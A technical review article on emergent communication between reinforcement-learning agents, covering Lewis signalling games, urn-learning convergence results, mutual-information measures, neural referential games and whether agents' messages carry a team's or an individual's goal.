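# Emergent communication between reinforcement-learning agents as evidence that a group represents a shared goal

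## How agents without a language come to signal

Emergent communication is signalling that trained agents develop because it raises their reward. Researchers give a group of artificial agents a task and a channel for sending symbols. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) explains that these symbols start with no semantics or rules of use. Any meaning they later have comes from the agents' use of them during the task. *A Survey on Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau et al., 2024) reviews 181 publications and traces much of the field's approach to a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969.

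These agents usually work as a team and share one score. If an observer could read the team's goal off its messages, the team might represent that goal in something like the way a single planner represents where it is going. Or the messages might show only that some members know things and pass them on to others. The answer depends largely on what "goal" means and what information a message carries. After defining a few terms, we can approach both questions most easily through a game small enough to work out by hand.

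Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions that brought a high reward become more likely. Its policy is the rule it currently follows, which gives a probability for each available action based on what the agent observes.

Researchers usually model a team as a cooperative game with partial observation. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this model. The world is in state s, and each agent i has only its own observation o_i of it. The agents' joint action a moves the world to a new state and yields a single reward R(s, a) for everyone. With a message channel, agent i can also act by producing a message m_i = f_i(o_i, h_i) from its observation and its internal state h_i. Each agent then combines the messages it receives into a summary c_i and draws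 its action from a policy π_i(o_i, c_i). This set-up does not fix what a message is about. Training adjusts f_i and π_i according to the reward.

The type of channel affects how far we can call the agents separate. If agents exchange vectors of real numbers, error signals can flow back through the channel during training, and Lazaridou and Baroni point out that the team then amounts to one large network. With discrete symbols, which Lewis's game uses, each agent learns from the reward alone and treats the others as part of its environment.

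### The Lewis game

Godfrey-Smith (2012) recounts in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* that Lewis devised his model as a reply to W. V. Quine's sceptical treatment of meaning. In the model, a sender sees the state of the world but can only send a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and then acts. Both gain if the act fits the state.

The smallest version of the game has two equally likely states (1 and 2), two signals (A and B) and two acts (1 and 2). Each player gets 1 if the act matches the state and 0 otherwise. The signal itself does not affect the payoff. A sender's strategy assigns a signal to each state and a receiver's assigns an act to each signal, so each player has four strategies. Both players receive the same average payoff, which the table gives for each pair of strategies. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2009) work out these payoffs in *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis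 signaling games*.

| Sender \ Receiver | A→1, B→2 | A→2, B→1 | always act 1 | always act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→A, 2→B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1→B, 2→A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| always A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| always B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. The two cells with payoff 1 are Nash equilibria, and Lewis called them signaling systems. In each system, every state has its own signal and every signal leads to the right act. The meaning of the signals is conventional in the sense that swapping A and B throughout turns one system into the other without changing the payoff. The convention is self-sustaining because a player who departs from it alone does strictly worse.

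The game also has worse equilibria. If the sender always sends A and the receiver always does act 1, the states are "pooled" and the pair wins half the time. Neither player can gain by changing alone, because the receiver ignores the signal and the signal carries no information about the state. The same is true when both players flip coins. To do better, both have to change in a coordinated way, but they have no language for arranging this.

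Lewis's answer relied on rational agents with common knowledge, who already have thoughts about one another. That is a lot to assume in an account of where meaning comes from. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later replaced the rational agents with natural selection and simple learning, and Godfrey-Smith regards this as the step that lets the model apply to creatures much simpler than humans. The model still assumes common interest. If sender and receiver want opposite things in every state, the receiver could use any informative signal against the sender, so at equilibrium no information passes. A team with a shared reward doesn't face this obstacle, because its designers have given the agents a common interest.

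Adding a third state, a third signal C and a third act makes possible an equilibrium called partial pooling, in which the signals only partly identify the state. For example, the sender sends A in both state 1 and state 2, and sends sometimes B and sometimes C in state 3. The receiver does act 3 on either B or C, and on A chooses between acts 1 and 2 by a coin flip. The pair always succeeds in state 3 and succeeds half the time in the other two, for an overall success rate of 2/3 if the states are equally likely. This wastes a signal, since B and C mean the same thing while A covers two states. But Barrett and Zollman (2008) show in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* that the pair does worse if the sender alone switches to A for state 1, B for state 2 and C for state 3. The receiver still answers B with act 3, so the pair now always fails in state 2 and still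 succeeds only half the time in state 1, which lowers its overall success rate to 1/2.

### How an arbitrary signal gains a use

In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues study the two-state game with what must be nearly the simplest learners possible. The sender has an urn for each state, each starting with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, each starting with one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal marked on it. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and does the act marked on it. Each puts its ball back in the urn it came from and, only if they won, adds another of the same kind.

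Here is one way the first four rounds might go. The urn columns give the ball counts after each round, as A:B for the sender and 1:2 for the receiver. The last column gives the chance of winning the next round.

| Round | State, signal, act | Sender's urn 1 | Sender's urn 2 | Receiver's urn A | Receiver's urn B | Chance of a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1:1 | 1:1 | 1:1 | 1:1 | 0.500 |
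| 1 | 2, A, 2 (win) | 1:1 | 2:1 | 1:2 | 1:1 | 0.514 |
| 2 | 1, A, 2 (loss) | 1:1 | 2:1 | 1:2 | 1:1 | 0.514 |
| 3 | 1, B, 1 (win) | 1:2 | 2:1 | 1:2 | 2:1 | 0.556 |
| 4 | 2, A, 2 (win) | 1:2 | 3:1 | 1:3 | 2:1 | 0.587 |

The first success happens by chance. Signal A had no more connection to state 2 than B did, and if the sender had drawn B, the pair could have started toward using B for state 2 instead. But the success changes two urns, one for each agent, making the sender more likely to send A in state 2 and the receiver more likely to answer A with act 2.

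The reinforcement also affects state 1, which did not occur in that round. Because A now tends to produce act 2, it has become a poor signal for state 1, and three in five of the pair's wins in that state will come through B. So B starts to acquire its own use before the pair has succeeded with it. By the fourth round the urns lean slightly towards one of the two signaling systems.

The chance of a win has a neat form. Write 1A for the number of A balls in the sender's urn 1, and so on for 1B, 2A and 2B. The receiver's urns add nothing new, because both players add balls on the same occasions, so the receiver's count for act 1 in urn A always equals 1A. The chance of winning the next round is then

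1/2 + (1A·2B − 1B·2A)² / [2(1A+1B)(2A+2B)(1A+2A)(1B+2B)].

After the first round this gives 1/2 + 1/72, the 0.514 in the table. The difference inside the first bracket measures how differently the sender treats the two states. When it is zero, the signals are useless and the pair wins half the time, which is the pooling case and the worst the pair can do. Argiento and colleagues prove that when the difference is not zero, learning on average pushes it further from zero, whether it is positive or negative, until the pair reaches a perfect code. Pooling is therefore unstable, because random draws move the difference away from zero and the rewards then tend to enlarge it.

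### What is proved about convergence, and where it fails

*Learning to signal* proves, as its main theorem, that urn learners in the two-state game with equally likely states converge to a signaling system with probability 1, so their long-run success rate tends to 100%. From the symmetrical start, each of the two codes has probability 1/2. The proof shows that the process converges and that it cannot settle on the ridge. The hardest part was showing that it also cannot get stuck at the edges, where some state or signal has almost disappeared from the record of wins.

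Even modest changes to the game can prevent this result. Suppose first that the states are not equally likely. If state 1 occurs 90% of the time, a receiver that ignores the signal and always does act 1 succeeds 90% of the time, so there is little pressure to do better. Argiento and colleagues report simulations in which learning sometimes ends this way. Skyrms, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, finds that evolving populations also sometimes pool instead of reaching a signaling system, and that pooling becomes more likely as the states' probabilities grow more unequal.

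The guarantee also fails with more than two states. Simulations of the three-state game had suggested that learners sometimes drifted into partial pooling, but convergence was so slow that Argiento and colleagues could not tell whether the drift was real and left the question open. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) settled it for any number of states and signals. The expected payoff rises on average from round to round and converges, but the resulting code may be flawed. The possible outcomes can be described by drawing a line between a state and a signal whenever the sender keeps using that signal for that state forever. Any pattern of lines has a positive probability of being the final outcome if every state and every signal has at least one line and each connected cluster contains either a single state or a single signal. Perfect codes satisfy this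 condition, but so do codes that give two signals to one state and make two other states share a signal.

When all states are equally likely, a flawed code's success rate is the number of clusters divided by the number of states, because each cluster contributes the same amount. A three-state code with one synonym and one shared signal has two clusters and succeeds 2/3 of the time, while the four-state equivalent succeeds 3/4 of the time. Barrett and Zollman's failed runs settled at these rates. They ran each game 1,000 times, with a million plays per run, and counted a run as a failure if its success rate was below 80%. The share of runs that failed was 9.6% with three states, 21.9% with four, and 59.4% with eight.

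Evolutionary models give similar results. Under the replicator dynamics, a standard model in which strategies with above-average payoff spread through a population, Huttegger and colleagues found that about 4.7% of starting points in the three-state game led to partial pooling. Huttegger (2007) had already shown in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* that partial communication can evolve with positive probability, so the result was not an artefact of stopping the simulations too early.

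The learning rule is partly responsible for these failures. Urn learners never discard a ball, so a partly successful habit keeps reinforcing itself. In the eight-state game, Barrett and Zollman tried a rule that adds two balls after a success and removes one after a failure, and the share of runs in the top band of success rose from 40.6% to 88.8%. Agents built from neural networks do not learn by the urn rule, so the theorems do not apply to them directly, and these agents might do better or worse. The equilibria still apply because they depend on the game rather than the learner. A network that has reached a partly pooled code cannot raise its reward by changing its own half of the code while its partner's half stays the same.

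A team that scores well may have a full code, a defective one or, if one state is common enough, no code at all. Telling these cases apart requires measuring what information the signals carry, independently of the score.

### Measuring what a signal carries

The standard measure is mutual information: how far knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a state S and a message M it is

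I(S; M) = Σ p(s, m) log₂ [ p(s, m) / (p(s) p(m)) ],

where the sum runs over all combinations of state and message, and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit the bit. One bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Skyrms measures the information in a single signal by how far it moves the probabilities of the states. Godfrey-Smith gives the formula as Σ p(s|m) log₂ [ p(s|m) / p(s) ]. The average of this quantity over all signals, weighted by how often each occurs, is the mutual information between signals and states.

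In the perfect two-state code, each state has probability 1/2 before the signal. After signal A, state 1 has probability 1 and state 2 has probability 0. State 1 contributes 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 and state 2 contributes 0, so A carries 1 bit. B also carries 1 bit, so the mutual information, which is the average over signals, is 1 bit. If the sender always sends A, each state still has probability 1/2 after the signal. Every term is then 1/2 × log₂ 1 = 0, so the mutual information is 0 bits.

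Partly informative signals get intermediate values. After four rounds, the sender in the worked example sends A a third of the time in state 1 and three quarters of the time in state 2, so its signals carry about 0.13 bits. The partly pooled three-state code carries 0.92 bits, compared with 1.58 (log₂ 3) for a perfect code. The pair that wins 90% of its rounds by always betting on the common state succeeds far more often than the partly pooled team, but its messages may carry 0 bits.

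High mutual information between states and messages does not guarantee success either. Suppose the sender sends A in state 1 and B in state 2, but the receiver responds to A with the act for state 2 and to B with the act for state 1. The messages carry a full bit about the state, yet the pair loses every round. Mutual information between states and messages describes how the sender uses messages, but doesn't show whether the receiver uses them. It also doesn't settle whether a message is better understood as a report on the state or as an instruction to act, and theories of what a signal means disagree on this.

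### Three things called the goal

Research on emergent communication uses the word "goal" for at least three different things, so a claim that messages "carry the goal" is hard to assess without knowing which one the claim is about.

The target is the object or place that a message is meant to pick out. The term comes from referential games, which are Lewis games in which the receiver must pick the sender's target out of several candidates. In an example from Lazaridou and Baroni, a neural network is given a picture of a dog and a picture of a car, with the car marked, and sends one symbol. A second network is given the same two pictures in random order and has to pick the car. The target is the state of a Lewis game under another name, and it is a goal only in the sense of something to aim at.

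A private goal is a task that one agent has and the others cannot see. Suppose one robot knows that a crate belongs in the north corner of a warehouse, but only its partner can lift crates. The first robot communicates to get the crate moved, whereas in a referential game, as Lazaridou and Baroni note, successful communication is the whole purpose. Chen and colleagues list goals and intentions, along with observations, among the things that agents may usefully exchange. The mathematics of the Lewis game still applies unchanged, because to the sender a private goal is one more thing that it observes and its partner does not.

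The shared reward is the score that training raises for all agents together, and it is often what people mean by a team's goal. It differs in kind from targets and private goals, which change from one episode to the next. In the Lewis game, the rule for the reward, that the act should match the state, is the same in every round. Because the rule never varies, there is no uncertainty about it to reduce, and its mutual information with any message is exactly zero. However good the code becomes, the messages in a basic Lewis game give information about the state but not about the rule. For a message to carry a goal in this measurable sense, the goal has to vary, and what the sender observes has to depend on it.

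The agents themselves do not appear to encode the rule to coordinate. Their urns contain balls marked A, B, 1 and 2, and none of these stands for "coordinate". They learn by doing more of whatever has been rewarded, which would work equally well in a game with no partner. Hu and colleagues remark that the players need not be aware that they are coordinating, or even that they are in a communication game. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, in *Some dynamics of signaling games*, make the same point about reinforcement learners in general, which need to observe only their own payoffs.

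One complication for the question about teams is that the shared reward can be identified only from both players together. A second pair of urn learners could follow the opposite rule and be rewarded when the act does not match the state. With two states, this is the same game with the acts relabelled, so the theorem still applies. The sender's urns alone don't reveal which rule a trained pair learned under, because 1→A, 2→B and 1→B, 2→A are equally likely under both rules. The same is true of the receiver's urns. Together, the two sets of urns do reveal the rule, because only one rule would have rewarded that combination. If both rules were equally likely beforehand, each player alone carries 0 bits of information about the reward and the pair carries 1 bit. Neither player has access to both sets of urns, so only an outside observer could identify the reward this way.

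## What messages say about a target in neural referential games

In the urn model of a Lewis game, the designer separates the states in advance by giving the sender one urn for each. A neural network that receives photographs isn't given separate states, so it has to learn which differences between pictures matter, and an observer then has to find out which ones it learned. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, began this line of work with a referential game that researchers still copy and modify. As in the earlier example of the dog and the car, each round uses photographs of two concepts, here drawn at random from a list of 463, and one photograph is marked as the target. The sender, which always gets the target first, sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver then guesses the target, and both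 agents receive 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise.

This payoff is the only feedback. However, a vision network already trained to recognise objects converts each photograph into a vector (a long list of numbers), which the agents receive instead of raw pixels.

Lazaridou and colleagues tested two kinds of sender. One had a built-in tendency to compare the two vectors number by number. After 50,000 training games, it and its partner won 100% of test rounds, using between 10 and 58 different symbols. The other, a generic network, won 99% of rounds and used only two symbols in most set-ups. To see what the symbols stood for, the researchers grouped the objects by the symbol each most often received as a target, then compared the groups with 20 familiar categories, such as mammals and weapons. They measured purity, the share of objects that belong to the majority category of their group.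 Purity reached 46% for the first sender, 27 points above chance. The two-symbol codes managed about 20%, 15 points above chance, and divided the objects roughly into living and non-living things. Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that the symbols seemed to capture general concepts rather than low-level visual properties.

The two-symbol codes cannot simply sort objects into two fixed categories. Suppose the sender always used A for living things and B for everything else. The receiver would have to guess whenever both pictures showed living things or both showed non-living things. Even if the symbols divided the objects evenly, this would happen in about half the rounds, and the pair would win only about 75% of the time. To win 99% with two symbols, the sender must consider the distractor (the other picture) as well as the target. A might mean "the more animal-like of the two" or "the brighter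 of the two". Purity does not distinguish this kind of comparison from a fixed category. A cow is more animal-like than most of the objects it could appear with, so it would usually receive A under either code.

### Agents that agree with each other but not with the pictures

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt the game and examined the agents' internal representations as well as their symbols. They kept the 463 concepts, gave the sender 100 symbols, and trained 100 pairs of agents that differed only in their random seeds.

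Each agent turns the incoming vector into a vector of its own. Comparing the two agents' vectors number by number would be pointless, since the third number in one network has nothing to do with the third number in the other. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, avoids this problem by comparing relations among pictures:

1. Take a set of pictures and compute, for every pair of them, how similar the sender's two vectors are. The measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions.
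2. Do the same with the receiver's vectors for the same pairs of pictures.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists of similarities. A value of 1 means that both agents order the pairs identically, from most alike to least alike, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

Putting the input vectors in place of one agent's vectors shows how far the other agent has kept the similarities that the vision network supplied. Bouchacourt and Baroni give two pairs of pictures that shifted especially far:

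| Pair of pictures | Similarity in the input | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two avocados | 0.82 | −0.27 | −0.59 |
| A cabin in a field and a telephone | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

In the input, the avocados are much the more similar pair. Both agents reverse the order, and they reverse it together.

The same pattern held across the whole set of pictures. Of the 100 pairs of agents, 96 learned to communicate, which Bouchacourt and Baroni defined as winning at least 80% of validation rounds. In these runs, the two agents' similarities correlated at 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the input. In the four failed runs, the correlation between the agents' similarities was 0.39, and both agents stayed closer to the input (0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver).

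Pictures of the same concept became less alike inside the agents. Their average similarity, on a standardised scale, fell from 1.94 in the input to 0.57 in the sender. This is evidence against a harmless explanation for the drift, that the agents were merging all dogs into a single category because the game never required them to tell one dog from another. Merging should have made pictures of the same concept more alike.

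Bouchacourt and Baroni gave their best pair of agents random noise vectors instead of pictures, and the pair won 95% of rounds, where guessing would win 50%. If the symbols stood for concepts, they should have been useless for noise, which contains none. The figure comes from a single run, so we cannot infer from it how common the ability is. But it shows that agents could score almost perfectly on photographs with a code that does not depend on anything a person would recognise in them.

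Bouchacourt and Baroni then presented 1,000 noise pairs to the sender twice, once with each member as the target. The sender's most probable symbol changed for more than 99% of the pairs. They took this as evidence that the symbol expresses a relation between the two inputs and not a stable property of either. This is plausible, but the swap alone is weak evidence for it. A sender with a fixed name for every input, drawn from 100 symbols, would also change its symbol in most swaps. Any sender that communicates successfully has to do so, because otherwise the receiver would get the same message whichever input was the target. A better test would keep the target and replace the distractor. This would often change the symbol if the sender were comparing the inputs, but not if it were using fixed names. The success of the two-symbol senders is better evidence for a relational code, because senders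 using fixed names could not have achieved it.

### Removing the low-level shortcuts

Lazaridou and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. In a second version of their game, the agents see different photographs of the same two concepts, so the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. Details that appear in only one agent's photograph therefore don't help them communicate. Purity rose slightly, from 41% to 45% in the closest comparison.

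When Bouchacourt and Baroni repeated this version, only 19 of 100 pairs learned it. In those pairs, the agents' representations again correlated more with each other (0.90) than with the input (0.40 and 0.37), and the best pair still won 87% of rounds when shown noise. In the 81 pairs that failed, the agents' representations still correlated at 0.74, so two networks can order pictures in much the same way without having a working code.

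Mihai and Hare (2021), in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, find the noise result unsurprising, because agents can win easily by computing something like a hash code. This is a short string, derived from the fine detail of an image, that identifies the image without describing it. If agents are doing this, the remedy is to make fine detail unreliable.

Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, tested this remedy in a harder game, with 128 candidate pictures and agents that had to learn to process images from scratch. Agents trained on identical pictures later picked the right one out of 128 new photographs 91.2% of the time. On noise they scored 43.4%, or 84.7% if the two agents shared a vision module, against a chance level of 0.8%. A second pair trained on versions of each picture that the researchers had randomly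 cropped, recoloured and blurred. This pair scored lower on new photographs, at 81.5%, but fell to chance on noise. Choosing between the pairs by reward would therefore have favoured the one with the less meaningful code. Failing on noise does not prove that symbols stand for object categories, but the second pair also reached 72% on categories absent from its training, so its code was not a list of memorised pictures.

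When agents can't use one shortcut, they may just switch to the next easiest feature. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), agents that viewed a scene from different positions could no longer rely on an object's absolute location. They settled on eight messages that mainly described colour.

A more direct approach is to penalise the drift of agents' representations away from the pictures. In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024) point out that two agents' representations can correlate highly either because both kept the structure of the input or because both lost it in the same way. They reproduced the drift with a newer vision network, then added a penalty that grows when any of three correlations falls (sender with receiver, sender with input, receiver with input). With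 the penalty, the agents' representations stayed close to the pictures and the agents communicated equally well. The task reward alone therefore does not determine whether representations follow the pictures. The penalty did not help the agents with harder pairs, such as a tree smashed into a car and a car smashed into a tree.

### Coordination without a common reading

In all these games one agent always sends and the other always receives. Agents that take turns can coordinate perfectly and still be mismatched in another way. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) studies a Lewis game with two states, red and green, and two acts, opening or closing a switch. The agents are in separate environments and share only the signal and the reward. The sender observes the state but not the act, and the receiver chooses the act without observing the state. Neither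 knows in advance which act goes with which state. Instead of a neural network, each agent keeps two tables, one of the rewards its signals have earned in each state when it was sending, and one of the rewards its acts have earned after each signal when it was receiving.

Kondylidis and colleagues counted the sender's intent as met if the receiver did what the sender would have done on receiving the same signal. They ran each experiment 1,000 times, with 10,000 rounds of training and another 10,000 after the agents changed partners.

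| Agents in training | Reward (maximum 1) | Intent met | Change | Later reward | Later intent met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.00 | 0.49 | A third agent joins | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Three, all pairs interact | 0.99 | 0.98 | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Three, one pair kept apart | 0.99 | 0.50 | That pair starts to interact | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Two agents can win every round even if each uses the same message differently when sending and receiving. Suppose agents P and Q must open a switch for red and close it for green. P sends message A for red, and Q responds by opening the switch, but Q sends A for green, and P responds by closing it. Every round succeeds, yet P sends A to have the switch opened and closes the switch when it receives A. The tables for sending and receiving are separate, so nothing in training pushes P to use A the same way in both roles. The two directions are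 in effect two Lewis games, and their codes match about half the time.

Adding a third agent removes this freedom if every agent interacts with every other. Q reads signals from both P and the new agent with a single table, so it can always respond correctly only if those two send the same code. The same is true of the other two pairs of senders, since each pair shares a reader. All three agents therefore send the same code, and an agent that reads the others' signals correctly would also read its own correctly.

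The argument depends on who interacts with whom as well as on the number of agents. With four agents in two groups, where agents at first interacted only across the groups, about half the runs again ended in misunderstandings. These appeared when the restriction was lifted, because agents with opposite codes cannot both communicate successfully with the same new partner.

"Misunderstanding" is perhaps a loaded word for this, because each direction taken alone is a perfect signaling system whose messages carry a full bit about the state. But the two directions use different codes, which can mislead an observer trying to infer the reward. P sends A when the state is red and closes the switch when it receives A. An observer who assumed that A means the same thing to P in both roles would infer that the switch should be closed when the state is red, which is the opposite of the rule the pair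 was trained on. Networks that use the same internal vocabulary for sending and receiving might avoid this problem, but these experiments do not test them.

Together with the image games, this shows that a good score, aligned representations, symbols for concepts and a common reading of the signals need not occur together, although a good score seems to guarantee the other three. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents succeeded and had closely aligned representations, but they had no symbols for the concepts in the pictures. Their different-image pairs that failed still had fairly well aligned representations. The agents of Kondylidis and colleagues succeeded without a common reading of the signals.

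### Information and co-adaptation

Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, give a way to locate such problems in the training objective. In their main game the receiver does not choose among candidates. It assigns a probability q(s|m) to every possible state s after message m, and both agents try to minimise the average of −log₂ q(s|m) for the true state. (Rita and colleagues use natural logarithms; base 2 gives the answer in bits.)

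Let p(s|m) be the true probability of the state after message m, given how the sender actually behaves. No receiver can do better than to match it. Adding and subtracting log₂ p(s|m) splits the loss into two parts:

loss = H(S|M) + average over messages of Σ p(s|m) log₂ [ p(s|m) / q(s|m) ].

H(S|M), which Rita and colleagues call the information loss, is the uncertainty about the state that remains after the message. It equals the initial uncertainty minus the mutual information, H(S) − I(S; M). The other part of the loss, the co-adaptation loss, measures how far the receiver's interpretation of the messages is from the best possible one for this sender. Training the receiver can reduce only the co-adaptation loss, while training the sender affects both parts.

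In the two-state game, a sender that always sends A leaves 1 bit of information loss, whatever the receiver does. With a perfect sender, information loss is zero, so any remaining loss is co-adaptation loss. The total is then 0.15 bits if the receiver gives the right state a probability of 0.9, and 3.32 bits if it has the code backwards and gives the right state a probability of only 0.1. The pair that exchanged a full bit but lost every round has this co-adaptation problem.

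Rita and colleagues trained pairs of networks on 4,000 of a million possible objects, each with six attributes that take ten values. The pairs scored above 99% on the training objects. The information loss fell to about zero on unseen objects too, so the sender's messages still distinguished them. But the co-adaptation loss grew on unseen objects while it kept shrinking on the training objects, which means the agents had overfitted to each other's handling of familiar cases. The receiver could not properly use the information in a message about a new object.

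A receiver's overfitting also harms the code itself. Rita and colleagues gave the finished code to a fresh receiver, which learned it from the training objects and then reconstructed unseen ones with an average score of 0.58. In another condition, they replaced the receiver with an untrained one after every update of the sender, and stopped training each replacement before it overfitted. A fresh receiver scored 0.95 on the resulting code. Removing the pressure to suit the receiver from the sender's objective lowered generalisation by 15 points, so the harm comes from suiting a receiver that has memorised its examples, not from the pressure itself. With photographs, replacing the receiver raised the score from 0.96 to 0.98 on the full ImageNet set and from 0.51 to 0.64 on a hundredth of it.

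Calling a code shared is therefore a claim about a range of objects and users, but the training score measures success only with the objects and partners used in training. Testing the code with a new receiver checks more of the claim, for much the same reason that a newcomer exposed the mismatched pairs in the switch game. If only partners that trained on a team's messages can interpret them, the messages may still coordinate the team, but it is harder to argue that they express a content available to any member.

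A code is easier to extend to new cases if it is compositional, meaning that its messages combine reusable parts, as "red square" does. In *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) review about ten years of attempts to produce such codes. They find that a vocabulary smaller than the number of meanings is clearly necessary, and that regularising or periodically resetting receivers helps. Most studies test whether agents can handle new combinations of familiar features, or measure topographic similarity, the correlation between how alike two objects are and how alike their messages are. These measures can disagree, since some codes generalise without scoring as compositional. Topographic similarity also penalises synonyms and free word order, which natural languages have, and it predicts generalisation poorly in the image games of Rita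 and colleagues. Bailey and colleagues estimate that most of the interesting results come from models with fewer than 6 million parameters, often with inputs that the designer has already divided into attributes. The same methods remain largely untested on larger networks and richer scenes.

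## Messages that carry one agent's private goal

A sender with a private goal needs something done, perhaps by another agent that cannot see the goal, whereas a sender in a referential game only has to identify a target. *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2018) puts agents with private goals in a simulated two-dimensional world with coloured landmarks.

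Each agent has a goal made of an action (go to a place, look at a place or do nothing), a location, and the agent that should act, which can be the goal's holder or another agent. At every time step an agent can move, shift its gaze, and either send one of 20 symbols to all the others or stay silent. Sending a symbol incurs a penalty. All agents run the same neural network and share one reward, summed over the whole group.

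An agent cannot send a location as coordinates, because the symbols are discrete and each agent sees the world from its own randomly rotated point of view, so there is no common "top" or "left". But every goal location coincides with a landmark that all the agents can see. The goal contains only a position, so the agents have to learn to match that position to a landmark and to use a symbol for the landmark's colour.

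### A request in two symbols

In a typical episode with two agents, one green and one blue, the blue agent sends two symbols and then nothing more. Mordatch and Abbeel label these symbols GOTO and BLUE for human readers, but to the agents they are two arbitrary members of the set of 20. BLUE stands for the blue landmark, where the green agent has to go. When the green agent receives GOTO, it heads for the centre of all the landmarks, which keeps it about equally far from each. When it receives BLUE, it turns towards the blue landmark. Meanwhile, the green agent has sent its own request, GOTO and GREEN, and the blue agent responds in the same way.

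The order of the symbols saves time, since a receiver that learns the action first can start moving before it knows the destination. A referential game could not produce this effect, because its receiver acts only once, after the whole message.

The blue agent's request leaves out who should act. With two agents the request is still clear, because an agent never needs to announce a task it can do itself, so any request must be for the other. In worlds with three agents, new symbols emerged for the agents' colours, separate from those for landmark colours. In one episode, the red agent sent GOTO, RED and BLUE-AGENT, while the blue agent sent RED-AGENT, GREEN and LOOKAT. The green agent sent nothing, because its goal was a task for itself. The order of symbols was no longer fixed, and each symbol contributed its part of the request independently.

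The agents also formed no symbols for anything the context already settled. When a world had only one landmark, the receiver had no uncertainty about the location, and no symbol for the landmark appeared. Nor did a symbol appear for an action when it was the only one possible. With three equally likely landmarks and one action, a complete request carries log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, and a second equally likely action raises this to log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. An observer who had only the symbols would therefore often recover only part of the goal and would need to know the situation to infer the rest.

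Communication raised the test reward from −0.920 to −0.392, where closer to zero is better. Without it, every agent went to the centre of the landmarks, the natural choice for an agent that doesn't know which landmark matters. The agents could not see one another in these runs, so the improvement had to come through the symbols. The reward is a group average, though, so it does not show how a particular receiver used a particular symbol.

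### The reward for predicting goals

These results look like strong evidence that a shared reward is enough to make agents communicate their goals. But the reward had an extra term. For each other agent j, the part of agent i's network that processes j's symbols also produced a guess ĝ_ij at j's goal g_j. At the end of the episode, at time T, training added

r_g = − Σ_{i≠j} ‖ ĝ_ij(T) − g_j(T) ‖²

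to the reward. The double bars give the distance between the guessed goal and the true one, with both written as lists of numbers. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different agents. The term is zero when all the guesses are perfect and becomes more negative as they get worse.

Suppose a goal is a single number, 0 or 1, with equal probability. An agent that receives no information does best to guess 1/2, and its squared error is always 1/4. If the sender uses one symbol for 0 and another for 1, the error can fall to zero. The pair has then gained 1/4 in reward, even if the receiver never acts on the goal. In general, the smallest average squared error a guesser can reach is the variance in the goal that remains once it has the messages. Raising r_g therefore means making the messages informative about goals, whatever the task requires.

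Mordatch and Abbeel added the term, which rewarded agents for correctly guessing each other's goals, because it helped training escape poor solutions in more complex worlds. They say that it encourages agents to convey their goals clearly. The guesses did not feed into the agents' choice of actions, but the part of the network that produced them also supplied information for acting. The term could therefore shape the receiver's internal states as well as the sender's symbols, so a private goal found in either place is partly a result of this added reward.

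The agents did not announce goals they could carry out alone. The prediction term covers these goals too, and other agents could not see them or guess them any other way. If the term had been the main influence on the messages, agents should have announced these goals as well. Their silence suggests that the needs of the task and the penalty for sending symbols influenced the content of messages more than the term did. It does not show that the code would have formed without the term, because Mordatch and Abbeel report no comparison of messages trained with and without it.

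Other features of the training also make the common code less of an achievement by separate agents. All agents run the same network, so each reads a symbol as its partner would, and the mismatched codes of the switch game cannot arise. Another reward term favours symbols that are already in frequent use. Each use of symbol k adds log[n_k / (α + n − 1)] to the reward, where n_k counts the uses of k so far, n counts the uses of all symbols and α is a constant. This discourages synonyms and, according to Mordatch and Abbeel, helps produce reusable parts such as GOTO. The symbols are also softened into continuous values during training so that error signals pass from receiver to sender. Lazaridou and Baroni regard a team as one large network when error signals pass between its agents in this way.

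### Conflicting requests, and requests without symbols

In training, no agent received two incompatible requests. Mordatch and Abbeel later tested what happens when two agents ask a third to go to different landmarks. The third agent averaged the two requests and headed for a point between the landmarks.

This is how the agents handle uncertainty in general. They go to the centre of all the landmarks when they have only GOTO, and to the centre of the matching landmarks when several have the colour named. The receiver seems to treat two clear but incompatible requests as one vague request. This is unsurprising, since the network pools what it extracts from the separate symbol streams before it chooses an action.

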